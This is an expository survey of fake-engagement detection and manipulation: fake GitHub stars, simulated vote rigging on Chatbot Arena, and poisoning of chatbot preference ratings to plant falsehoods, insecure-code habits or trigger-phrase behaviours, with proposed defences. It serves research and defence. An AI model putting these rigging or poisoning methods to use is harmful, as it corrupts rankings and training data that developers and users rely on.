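Hooi and colleagues prove that the set FRAUDAR returns is at least half as dense as the densest set that exists. They use this bound to calculate how much fraud could go unnoticed. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews, for example, 50 accounts reviewing 100 products would have to post fewer than 100 reviews in total, an average of less than two per account and under 2% of the possible pairs, to be sure of going unnoticed. However, the guarantee concerns density, and a dense group may still be honest.

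On a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR flagged a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible follows between them present. The team then labelled a sample by hand without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had flagged. They judged 57% of the sampled followers to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar follower counts. The comparison is fair because the labels came from profiles and tweets, which FRAUDAR hadn't used. The other 43% of the sampled followers showed no sign of fraud beyond their place in the group.

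### Single-use accounts and slow campaigns

Both algorithms assume that a seller has a limited number of accounts and must reuse them, an assumption Beutel and colleagues state explicitly. The table shows what happens when a seller changes tactics.

| Method | What it needs | Each account acts once | Clicks spread over months |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarScout's test for nearly empty accounts | Each account's full history | Works, unless the accounts add other activity | Flags the accounts, but the project escapes if it never gets more than 50 fake stars in a month |
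| CopyCatch | Timestamps, and accounts that return to the same items | Finds no group | Misses clicks outside the time window |
| FRAUDAR | Accounts that return to the same items | Finds no dense group | Unaffected, because it ignores dates |

FRAUDAR does badly against single-use accounts. If 1,000 accounts all star the same project, which has no other stars, and do nothing else, the group has a density of only 0.14, compared with 0.73 for the four accounts in the example, which gave 12 stars in total.

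A seller doesn't need single-use accounts to evade detection. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo that used three million fake accounts to follow 20 customers. With that many accounts, each can serve a few customers and then sit idle. The same study found that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to sellers spreading activity across accounts in this way.

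StarScout's test for nearly empty accounts covers part of the gap, but the accounts of real newcomers can look just as empty. Suppose a teacher asks 60 students to join GitHub, star the course project and copy it, and none of them uses the site again. If few other people star the project, the project meets every condition for a fake star campaign.

Hao He and colleagues say that StarScout's evidence alone can't justify punishment. Even if 99% of the projects it flags had fake stars, about 180 would be flagged wrongly. The researchers reported the malware they found to GitHub, but did not report the other projects for suspected fake stars. GitHub could check those projects against data that outsiders lack, such as IP addresses. It could also discount suspicious stars, so the teacher would lose some stars but keep the project.

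### Crowds that arrive together

Honest people also act at the same time, especially after a news story. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) followed 138 projects after someone posted them on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers. On average they gained 121 stars within a day and 289 within a week, more than many orders of paid stars would deliver.

CopyCatch rarely flags genuine users by mistake when they have only one project in common. It might flag fifty enthusiasts who star every famous AI project, because their stars could fall within StarScout's 30-day window. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, gained 111,967 stars in April 2023. Some accounts that seem to star famous projects as camouflage may therefore belong to fans. StarScout's later filter keeps the projects from being flagged, because stars from other users greatly outnumber those from these accounts.

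Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, tested the stars of 15 AI agent projects. They flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was blank, or the project gained at least 50 stars in the same hour. These criteria flagged 16.8% of AutoGPT's stars.

The figures fit a crowd of genuine users quite well. About 61% of AutoGPT's stars arrived in those busy hours, and about 28% of all its stars came from accounts with blank profiles. If blank profiles were no more common in busy hours than at other times, about 17% of stars would meet both conditions. The share flagged is almost exactly that, whereas stars bought from blank accounts should have pushed it higher.

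Langflow, a tool for building AI agents with little code, is harder to explain. It gained only 117 stars in its busiest hour, compared with AutoGPT's 1,231, but 27% of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old, against 2.6% for AutoGPT. Most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have drawn attention to it. A tool for people who write little code might also attract many newcomers to GitHub. Any other activity by those accounts would help explain the pattern.

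### Accounts run by AI

Fake accounts used to be easier to recognise because realistic activity took work. In the fake star campaigns that He's team identified, 78% of the accounts did almost nothing but give stars. Another 15% looked more realistic, with projects and code of their own, and the team sometimes couldn't tell whether they were real. Language models make such code easy to produce, so this second group will probably grow.

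According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts on social media already vary the time between posts and imitate the language of real communities. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites a simulation in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate against bots run by language models.

AI agents can also act together without a seller directing each step. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that agents can reproduce the patterns of real influence campaigns without direct human control. Agents could also cause false positives. If thousands of programmers let agents built on the same model choose their tools, the agents might star the same new project on the same day without anyone planning it.

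Some newer detectors compare what accounts write as well as whom they promote. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one, FraudSquad, that combines the wording of reviews with the network of reviewers, but GitHub stars have no wording to compare.

*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) studied a social platform for AI agents and classed 115,232 of 174,458 agents as puppets. A test for near-identical text flagged 80,960 agents, a test for posts less than a second apart flagged 98,504, and a test for groups posting together flagged only 27.

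The last test required more than ten agents to post in the same thread within five seconds, so the result doesn't show that a 30-day test would fail. Rapid posting is also weak evidence of a common owner, since any automated agent can post quickly, and an operator can avoid detection by telling the agents to wait. The text test doesn't apply to stars.

Sellers of fake stars have to use their accounts to star paying customers' repositories, however human the accounts look. A seller with 200 convincing accounts and 50 customers has to use the same accounts repeatedly, and CopyCatch or FRAUDAR may detect the repetition. To avoid that, the seller needs more accounts and has to use each one less, so the price of a new account matters more than how human it looks.

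## Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people vote on AI models' answers, so its votes resemble the ratings that train chatbots more than GitHub stars do. Researchers have used records of real votes to simulate how many rigged votes it would take to change the rankings, and whether checks on individual voters would catch them.

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. According to LMSys' *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024), the research collective behind it gave it a separate website in September 2024 to make it more independent. It became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and that it sells AI developers detailed analyses based on its users' feedback.

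### From two answers to a score

The user reads the two anonymous answers and picks the better one or calls a tie. The site then reveals which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the official rankings.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that many reward models use, but on a different scale:

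P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400)),

where a and b are the two models' scores. A 100-point lead gives a model a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance.

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely, by minimising the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all votes. A tie counts as one win for each model.

The software fits all the scores together, so a vote can change the scores of models that weren't being compared. Suppose models T and A have split their past votes evenly. If A then wins a series of votes against B, A's score rises, and so does T's, because the software rates two models that split their votes evenly as about equally good.

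### Votes as training data

Arena's votes can be used to train models as well as rank them. Arena removes details that identify users, then shares conversations in public research datasets and in private evaluations with AI companies. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies that test unreleased models on the site also receive conversation data to help improve those models. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. A company that used them for preference tuning would train on any rigged votes among them.

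*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical paper from April 2025, estimated that OpenAI and Google together had received over 39% of all Arena data, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. It also reported that a model trained on 70% Arena data scored 112% higher than its baseline on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena users' questions.

That gain probably overstates how much the data helps elsewhere, since the test questions come from the same site. The comparison also covers Arena data as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the votes. Still, the gain gives companies a reason to want the data.

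*The Leaderboard Illusion*'s corresponding authors were at Cohere, which has its own models on Chatbot Arena. LMArena disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and said it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve users' experience.

### How few votes change a ranking

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the rankings in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They had reported the weakness to Chatbot Arena in August 2024, and three members of its team joined the study. Their involvement made the simulator realistic, but it also meant that the site's own developers helped assess its defences.

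The site's main protection is anonymity, because voters who can't tell which model wrote an answer can't consistently favour a particular model. But models differ in word choice. For most of the 22 models that Huang and colleagues tested, a simple program that counted words could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. The site discards votes when a model names itself in its answer, but this doesn't prevent voters from identifying a model by its style.

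The team then added rigged votes to a copy of the site's records, which held 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users. The simulated attacker voted only after recognising the target model, and misidentified 5% of answers. The attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place, about 3.5% of the 20,071 votes that model already had.

The attacker had to submit many more prompts than votes because the site chooses models at random and seldom picked the target. Those 696 votes took about 45,000 interactions (prompts submitted with or without a vote). Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes and about 206,000 interactions.

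Models with fewer votes were easier to move up the rankings. The lowest-ranked model in the study had 2,443 votes and rose four places with 381 rigged votes. New models could be vulnerable for the same reason. Arena can list a model once it has 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more.

All of this happened offline, and the site told the researchers that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings. One person has claimed in an online forum to have rigged votes on the live site and won thousands of dollars by betting on the rankings. The site replied that it had defences against such an attack but did not confirm that it had found and blocked those votes, so the claim remains unresolved. The forum removed the post at the site's request. The claim still suggests that betting could give people with no stake in any AI company a motive to rig votes.

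### Testing one voter at a time

Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test to detect malicious voters. Its null hypothesis is that an account's votes come from the same distribution as honest users' votes. To run the test, the operator must know how honest users tend to vote, which it can estimate from past votes if most of those were honest.

The test works as follows:

1. Find the probability that an honest user would cast each of the account's votes, and multiply these probabilities to get L.
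2. Calculate T = −2 ln L, which is larger when the votes are less likely.
3. Simulate many honest users who cast the same number of votes, and calculate T for each.
4. Find the share of simulated users whose T is at least as large as the account's. This share is the p-value, and the test flags the account if it is below 0.01.

Across ten pairs of models where honest users choose the favourite 70% of the time, an honest user would pick about three underdogs, which gives a T of 12.2. An account that picked eight underdogs would have a T of 20.7 and a p-value of about 0.002, so the test would flag it. An account that picked seven would have a p-value of just over 0.01, so the test would not flag it.

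In this example, an account needs at least four votes before the test can flag it, even if it picks the underdog every time. Three such votes have a probability of 0.027, and four have 0.008. The users in Huang's dataset cast an average of 3.5 votes each, so many accounts would have too few votes for the test to flag them.

The test also works poorly when two models are closely matched. If honest users split evenly between them, every sequence of votes is equally likely, and someone who always chooses the same model gets the same T as everyone else. Votes that promote a strong model are hard to detect too, because honest users already prefer it to most of its opponents.

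The simulated attackers were easiest to catch when they voted at random on pairs that didn't include their target. But some honest people also vote at random, so a test that catches these attackers could also flag a bored student who isn't trying to help any model. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, distinguish apathetic users, who may click without caring, from adversarial ones. They also describe arbitrary votes, which reflect personal taste on questions with no single right answer.

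Even if every honest user voted in the same way, a cutoff of 0.01 could flag up to about 4,800 of the 477,322 users by chance. The site could discount the flagged users' votes, and the rankings would lose little accuracy if many of those votes were random.

A more careful attacker can use the public leaderboard to vote like an honest user whenever the target model is not in the matchup. In Huang's simulations, such attackers easily avoided detection. The researchers responded by adding random errors to the published scores. An attacker who copied the published ranking would then disagree with honest users in ways the operator could predict.

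The operator can test whether a voter is following the false scores by dividing each vote's probability under the false scores by its probability under the true ones, then multiplying these ratios together. Suppose honest users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply the reverse. Each vote for B multiplies the running ratio by 1.5, and each vote for A divides it by 1.5. An attacker who followed the false scores would vote for B 60% of the time, and would typically need to cast about 57 votes in total before the ratio reached 100.

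Huang's experiments found that larger errors would expose the attacker sooner but give honest readers a less accurate ranking. False scores would also be awkward for a site that now publishes its ranking code and some of its data so that outsiders can check the results.

### Why rate limits make the voter test weaker

Huang and colleagues put the cost of an attack at

⌈N / m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

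N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number the site allows per account. The other terms are the prices of an account, an action and the program that recognises the target. The brackets mean the number of accounts is rounded up. With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is roughly the price of the program, which the team estimated at no more than $440.

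Requiring users to log in through an email address, phone number or social media profile raises the price of an account. Honest users usually have one already, so they pay nothing extra, although some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. A rate limit lowers m and forces the attacker to get more accounts. The table applies several limits to the attack that needed 45,000 interactions and 696 votes.

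| Interactions allowed per account | Accounts needed | Average rigged votes per account |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 696 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 15.5 |
| 100 | 450 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 900 | 0.8 |

A strict limit on interactions per account makes the attack more expensive, but it also leaves each account with too few votes for the voter test. With a limit of 100, the average account casts one or two rigged votes, so it could not be distinguished from an honest newcomer by testing voters individually. The operator would have to look for groups of accounts that act together, as CopyCatch and FRAUDAR do.

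A limit of 100 would add only $900 to the attack if an account cost $2, but $9,000 if each account needed its own $20 phone number. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest users do, for example the median, but a limit at the median would also stop half of them from doing as much as they normally would.

The site can also make an attack more expensive by requiring users to solve a puzzle that is hard for bots, or by ignoring prompts that someone has used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that training the program to recognise the target's answers to a new prompt would cost about $2.20. If all 45,000 interactions needed new prompts, the total would be $99,000. If the site checked only the prompts attached to votes, the attacker would need 696 new ones, which would cost about $1,500.

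Even the lower figure may be too high. Researchers at Sea AI Lab and two universities later built a program that could often recognise models from their answers to prompts it had never seen, so it would not need retraining for each new prompt. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence could fully stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people.

### Votes that help an absent model

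In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker trying to raise a target model's ranking. A vote between any two models can affect a third model's ranking, so the attacker tried to recognise both models in every comparison and then cast whichever vote would most help the target, even when the target was not one of the two.

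In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes raised six target models by about ten places on average. Voting only when the target appeared raised them by about four. The first method raised 22 other models, most of which started higher, by only about two places on average. These vote counts are comparable to Huang's interaction counts because Min and colleagues count every comparison, including those where the attacker abstains.

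In another simulation, the target model rose five or six places without appearing in any of the rigged votes. This makes rigged votes harder to trace than bought citations. Investigators can always see who received a citation, but a rigged vote may not include the model it is meant to help.

One of three defences that Min and colleagues tried was to detect accounts that made the same choice many times in a row, such as abstaining whenever the target was absent, and discard their next 200 votes. Even with the threshold set at 100 identical choices, this removed 80% of the gain from that kind of attack. An attacker can avoid detection by making random choices instead.

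The voter test that Huang and colleagues had designed could catch those random choices. It also caught one version of the new attack, until the attacker made about 20% of its votes resemble ordinary ones. The detection rate then fell to 20%, while the target kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. Another version of the attack was hard to detect even when the attacker didn't disguise any votes this way.

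The last defence filtered individual votes, so it did not depend on how many accounts the attacker had. It discarded a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was above a cutoff. At a cutoff of 70%, the strictest tried, the two versions of the attack still gained six and seven places, compared with ten and nine at 90%.

The filter can't remove rigged votes between closely matched models, because either result is plausible. It also removes honest votes. At a cutoff of 70%, it would discard every vote for the weaker of two models more than about 147 points apart. If honest users preferred the stronger model 71% of the time, the other 29% of their votes would be lost, and the stronger model would appear to win every time. A model that had become worse since its early votes could keep its high rank, because the filter would discard many of the votes against it.

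### Arena's safeguards in 2026

These results date from early 2025, and the site has changed since. When Huang and colleagues published their study, it already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding reCAPTCHA (Google's test for bots) and login. Arena mentions none of these checks in its current evaluation policy, and in its FAQ it invites people to cast as many votes as they like. Keeping the limits secret may be sensible, since Facebook did the same for fake Likes, but outsiders then can't judge how well the site would resist the simulated attacks.

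Each rigged vote should matter less as the total number of votes grows, but the site also ranks more models. According to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), the main text leaderboard had 5.8 million votes for 339 models in April 2026. Since each vote involves two models, that is about 34,000 votes per model, compared with about 26,000 in the simulations. These figures give little reason to think an attack would now need ten times as many votes.

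In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, 10% of which it had been turning into comparisons between two random models. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models whose maker had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry calculation. This works for biases that the operator has identified and can measure, but when a group of accounts has a secret target, the operator doesn't know what to add a term for.

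Arena now also shows the range of ranks a model could plausibly have, alongside its exact rank. This discourages readers from making too much of a one-place lead. But the range accounts for chance, not for organised voting, and enough rigged votes would narrow it just as honest votes do.

Since June 2026, Arena has ranked AI agents not only by votes but also by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the files they produce, express disapproval or try again. Fake accounts could imitate these actions too, though each would require a more elaborate session than a vote. The simulations by Huang's and Min's teams don't cover this kind of manipulation.

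The best-known controversy over the rankings was about which version of a model was ranked, not about rigged votes. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and the software developer Simon Willison described the scandal that followed when the version at the top of the leaderboard turned out not to be the one Meta had released. Companies could also test several versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated from simulations that choosing the best of ten versions could add about 100 points to a score. No test of voters would detect this selection, because every vote could be honest.

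Companies may still test several versions of a model, but Arena now marks a score from votes cast before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy for lucky early results, because the luck should not carry over to the new votes. A company that shows a score before the model's public release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

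Arena's changelog entries from April to October 2026 mention no rigged votes. If the company found some, it could delete them and recalculate the scores. Similarly, in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since 1 July. The changelog gives no reason for this and doesn't suggest that anyone had rigged the earlier votes. A company that had already trained a model on rigged votes could not correct the model so easily.

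Arena publishes its ranking code and a portion of its voting data, so outsiders can check some of its calculations by recomputing scores from the released votes. Its FAQ lists prompts, results and pairs of models among the data it releases, but not which account cast each vote. Without that information, outsiders can't look for accounts that vote alike.

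## Steering a model with few ratings

In the Chatbot Arena simulations, an attacker needed 696 votes to move the second-ranked model into first place. For a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, the comparable question is how many ratings would change what it tells other users. If a few hundred are enough, tests for unusual volume can't help much, because twenty accounts could supply them with a dozen or so ratings each.

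### One user, 200 ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues simulated such an attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, which they posted in July 2025 and later presented at a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't edit the model's answers or the training data.

The attacker writes prompts that lead the model to state a false claim sometimes and the truth otherwise, then gives the false answers a thumbs-up and the true ones a thumbs-down. Both kinds of answer are needed because there would be nothing to reward if the model never stated the false claim, and little for training to change if it always did. This mix is easy to get even from a much stronger model than the ones the team trained. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time.

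For training, the team mainly used KTO, a method that learns from single rated answers instead of pairs and so suits thumbs ratings. For each rating it minimises

1 − σ( f β [ r − z ] ),

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write that answer since training began, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. The symbols σ and β mean the same as in the DPO formula. A thumbs-up therefore makes the answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely. The formula has no term for who gave the rating, so 200 ratings from one person have the same effect as the same ratings from 200 people.

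Most of the experiments used 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. At one rating a minute, an attacker could submit those 200 in three hours and 20 minutes. The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model.

| What the attacker promoted | Chosen when the model had two options | Given in a free answer |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up animal called a "wag" | 65%, up from 5% | No lasting effect |
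| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | 81%, up from 34% | No lasting effect |
| Code that skips a website security check | 53% | 60% |

The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly moved, so a routine benchmark would not have exposed the attack.

The middle column overstates how well the attack would work in ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to choose between a truth and a falsehood. When the team asked what a wag was, the model answered from its earlier training, even in runs with 2,000 planted ratings out of 5,000. A preliminary run with 5,000 planted ratings out of 10,000 produced false content in 16% of free answers. On their workshop poster, Hillel's team reported rates of 11% for made-up animals and 8% for financial news at large volumes. A few ratings were therefore enough to change the model's factual answers only in the multiple-choice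 test.

The result for code is worrying because 200 ratings were enough to make the model write the request the unsafe way, rather than the safe way, in most of its answers. The model could already write it both ways. This fits Hillel and colleagues' suggestion that making a model favor one of two existing habits is easier than overwriting what it has learned with a new claim.

They also found that the number of planted ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. They attribute this to planted ratings all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. If that is right, the easiest targets are subjects that honest users seldom rate, and a larger user base protects those subjects only if some of the new users ask about them.

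The attack's effect depended heavily on the training method. With DPO, the same attack had an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on free answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but KTO reached 65% on the same questions.

### How close this is to a real product

The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* has the same access as a chatbot's users, and companies do train on users' ratings. Meta does so without major filtering. The rest of the set-up is less realistic.

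Both models that Hillel's team trained have about seven billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The "ordinary" ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model, not a product's users, scored the answers. The team also used few ratings. Meta assembled a million examples, so 100 planted ratings would have been one in 10,000, compared with the one in 100 that the team tried.

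At Meta, a false claim would also have had to get past the separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. Companies may have private safeguards, which Hillel and colleagues acknowledge they could not test. The researchers contacted the major providers about the weakness.

The study is good evidence that ordinary ratings can teach a model a specific falsehood or bad habit. It gives little indication of how many ratings this would take with a commercial chatbot, so 200 should not be read as an estimate for one.

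### From 5% of the labels to 0.3%

Earlier attacks on preference data mostly assumed more access than a user has. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) simulated a dishonest annotator who wants the model to write longer answers, since many companies charge by length. Their method, RankPoison, reversed 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. It chose pairs whose rejected answer was much longer than the preferred one and whose reversal would do little harm to safety training.

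The resulting model wrote longer answers than a clean one on 73% of prompts. Reversing the same number of labels at random, among pairs where the longer answer had lost, produced a model that did so on only 57%. Random reversal was also easier to notice because it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, while RankPoison's careful choice of labels raised it to 9.9%.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared 21 models in *PoisonBench*. They altered 3% of the preference data to make a model mention a brand or a political topic whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. Averaged over four such targets, the rise in mentions ranged from under one percentage point to 82 points across models, and larger models were not reliably safer. In a second test, altering 5% of the data made the models less helpful when the phrase appeared.

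Fu and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose in a straight line with the share of altered data, and concluded that even a small amount could change a model dramatically. Their own figures are less alarming. For Llama-3-8B and the word "Tesla", the fitted line is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the altered share. At r = 0.03 the line predicts about 74 times as many mentions as at zero. At r = 0.001, or 0.1% of the data, it predicts only 15% more, starting from a frequency of about 0.06%. On this evidence a very small share does very little. The experiment also can't separate share from number, because in a dataset of fixed size the two rise together.

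An attacker may not need to submit any ratings to steer a model. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), ten simulated users contributed 1% of the training prompts and no ratings, so a company that screened only its ratings would not have detected them. They chose prompts that drew toxic answers the reward model still scored highly, so training reinforced those answers. The tuned models' toxicity was 27% to 227% higher when a prompt contained the attackers' chosen word.

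Some attacks have needed even less altered data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which altering 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a hidden harmful behaviour through DPO, and another that manipulated reward models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. But some of those attackers choose labels by computing how each one will affect training, which requires knowledge of the data and the model that a chatbot's users don't have.

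Other results show that a small share of poisoned ratings is often not enough to steer a model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in a DPO experiment. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but gave such answers to only 30% and 7% of new prompts. A model can learn to prefer an answer without learning to write it, which may also be why free-form answers in *LLM Hypnosis* were much harder to change.

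Theoretical results are mixed too. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, by Nika, Nöther and colleagues, analyses how many invented preferences an attacker would need to impose a chosen behaviour on a model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites that analysis as showing that the number may have to be large, then studies attackers who flip existing labels instead. The analysis offers limited reassurance, because imposing a complete pattern of behaviour is a much bigger task than making one kind of code slightly more likely.

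Spoiling the ratings as a whole also requires corrupting many of them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupt before the reward signal fell by half. Scores on the usual accuracy test barely fell. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, and someone reverses a third of the labels at random. The reward model learns that people prefer A 67% of the time, which gives A a lead of only 0.69 points. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it is still perfect on this pair.

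Wu also secretly swapped people's choices and then asked them about the result. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so a company that suspected tampering could learn little by asking users to confirm their preferences.

There is less research on defences. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of flipped labels, and describes protection against attackers with a specific goal as a gap in the field. Companies can avoid the problem when a program can check the model's answer, for instance by running the code it wrote. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on such checks uses no outside preferences that an attacker could poison. But ratings are often used to judge qualities that no program can check, such as whether an answer was kind.

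### Looking for the effect of each rating

If a few hundred ratings can steer a model, it makes sense to look for ratings that moved it in a bad direction, however many there are and whoever gave them. Influence functions estimate how the finished model would change if one rating had counted slightly more, without retraining the model for each rating.

To decide whether a change is bad, the method needs a validation set, a small collection of ratings that the company trusts. The influence of rating i is

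I(i) = − g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient for rating i, meaning how the prediction error on that rating changes as each model parameter changes. The gradient g_val is the same quantity for the trusted ratings, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. A positive result means that giving rating i more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted ratings.

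Suppose a toy reward model has a single parameter, w, which is the bonus it gives to the longer of two answers. Half the raters chose the longer answer and half the shorter, so training leaves w at zero. The gradient is then −0.5 for each rating for the longer answer and +0.5 for each rating for the shorter, and H is 0.25. If the one trusted rating is for the shorter answer, each rating for the longer answer has an influence of −(0.5 × −0.5) / 0.25 = +1, and each rating for the shorter has an influence of −1. The method would then flag everyone who chose the longer answer, whereas it would flag everyone who chose the shorter one if the trusted rating were for the longer.

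Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 preference pairs published by Anthropic and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a separate test, they flipped 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones. They then trained the model and checked whether influence scores identified the flipped labels.

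Influence scores had an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5. Simpler statistical detectors had an AUC of about 0.6. Influence scores also beat GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs directly, but both models are old and a current one might do better.

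An AUC of 0.80 is useful for choosing which ratings to inspect but is a poor basis for deleting them. If the scores for flipped and honest labels follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of the flipped labels means flagging about 36% of the honest ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the company would flag about 3,600 honest ratings to catch 80 planted ones.

Results on Anthropic's original labels were qualitatively similar. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they agreed with 38 of the suspicious labels and called the other 15 ties.

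The hard part is choosing a trusted set that suits the purpose. The set can be small, since 50 examples were enough to detect the biases. Min and colleagues built one set of concise, helpful answers to find length bias and another of objective answers to find sycophancy. When they took the trusted ratings from a different dataset, the AUC for length fell to 0.62. A company looking for planted ratings would find it even harder to choose a suitable set, because it wouldn't know what the planted ratings were about. A trusted set of concise answers probably wouldn't help it detect a campaign to spread false news of a stock-market fall.

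Testing many trusted sets takes little extra time. For 100,000 preference pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11 hours, and the influence calculation that followed took 92 seconds. A company could compute and compress the gradients once, then test a set for each subject it worried about, such as insecure code, medical advice or an upcoming election. The estimates may become less accurate for larger models, and the team couldn't check them against exact values because those require too much computation.

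Investigators could also add up influence scores across accounts. Each planted rating has a tiny effect, but 200 that all push the model the same way would stand out in the total. Min's team studied habits that many raters share and did not test this.

### When every rating is honest

Finding false ratings is not enough, because true ratings can also mislead a model. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that the organisation collecting the ratings can cause this just by choosing who rates what. Every rater answers honestly and does the same amount of work as before.

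Suppose Alice tends to find health answers unsafe and Bob tends to find political answers unsafe. If Alice rates a political answer and Bob rates a health answer, both answers may well be rated safe. If they swap, both answers may be rated unsafe. In either case, each person gives one honest rating and each answer receives one rating.

To test this on real judgments, the researchers used a dataset in which 104 people had each assessed the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They pretended that each person had time for only three of 104 training conversations and that each conversation would get three judgments, 312 in all. The collector studied people's past judgments of 100 other conversations, predicted who would object to what, and chose the assignment with the most predicted objections. It could not change anyone's workload or the number of men and women assessing each conversation.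 The researchers then trained a small language model on the judgments and had it rate new conversations.

The collector's choice raised the share of conversations that the model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points, compared with the average of six assignments that ignored people's views. When the researchers split the same dataset differently, the rise was only 5 points, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 13. With a second language model, the rises were 37 and 2 points. The rise may be smaller on the second split partly because the model flags a conversation only when its score crosses a threshold. In an earlier comparison on that split, models trained on neutral assignments flagged nothing, which suggests that most scores were far enough below the threshold to rise a lot without crossing it.

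So the 63 points are an extreme case, but the method is powerful. To produce the same training data in that split by falsifying judgments, someone starting from a neutral assignment would have had to reverse at least 94 of the 312, or 30%. A search for false ratings would not detect the method, because it doesn't falsify any.

The result matters for user ratings because equal numbers of ratings per person and per answer can make the data look sound. A company that capped each account at three ratings and balanced its raters by sex could still end up with a badly skewed model. With thumbs ratings, users usually choose which answers to rate instead of having a collector assign them, so users could skew a model too. Fifty people who sincerely dislike a politician could agree to rate only answers about that politician. Their ratings would be honest but would overstate how many independent users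 felt that way. The experiments did not test a group like this.

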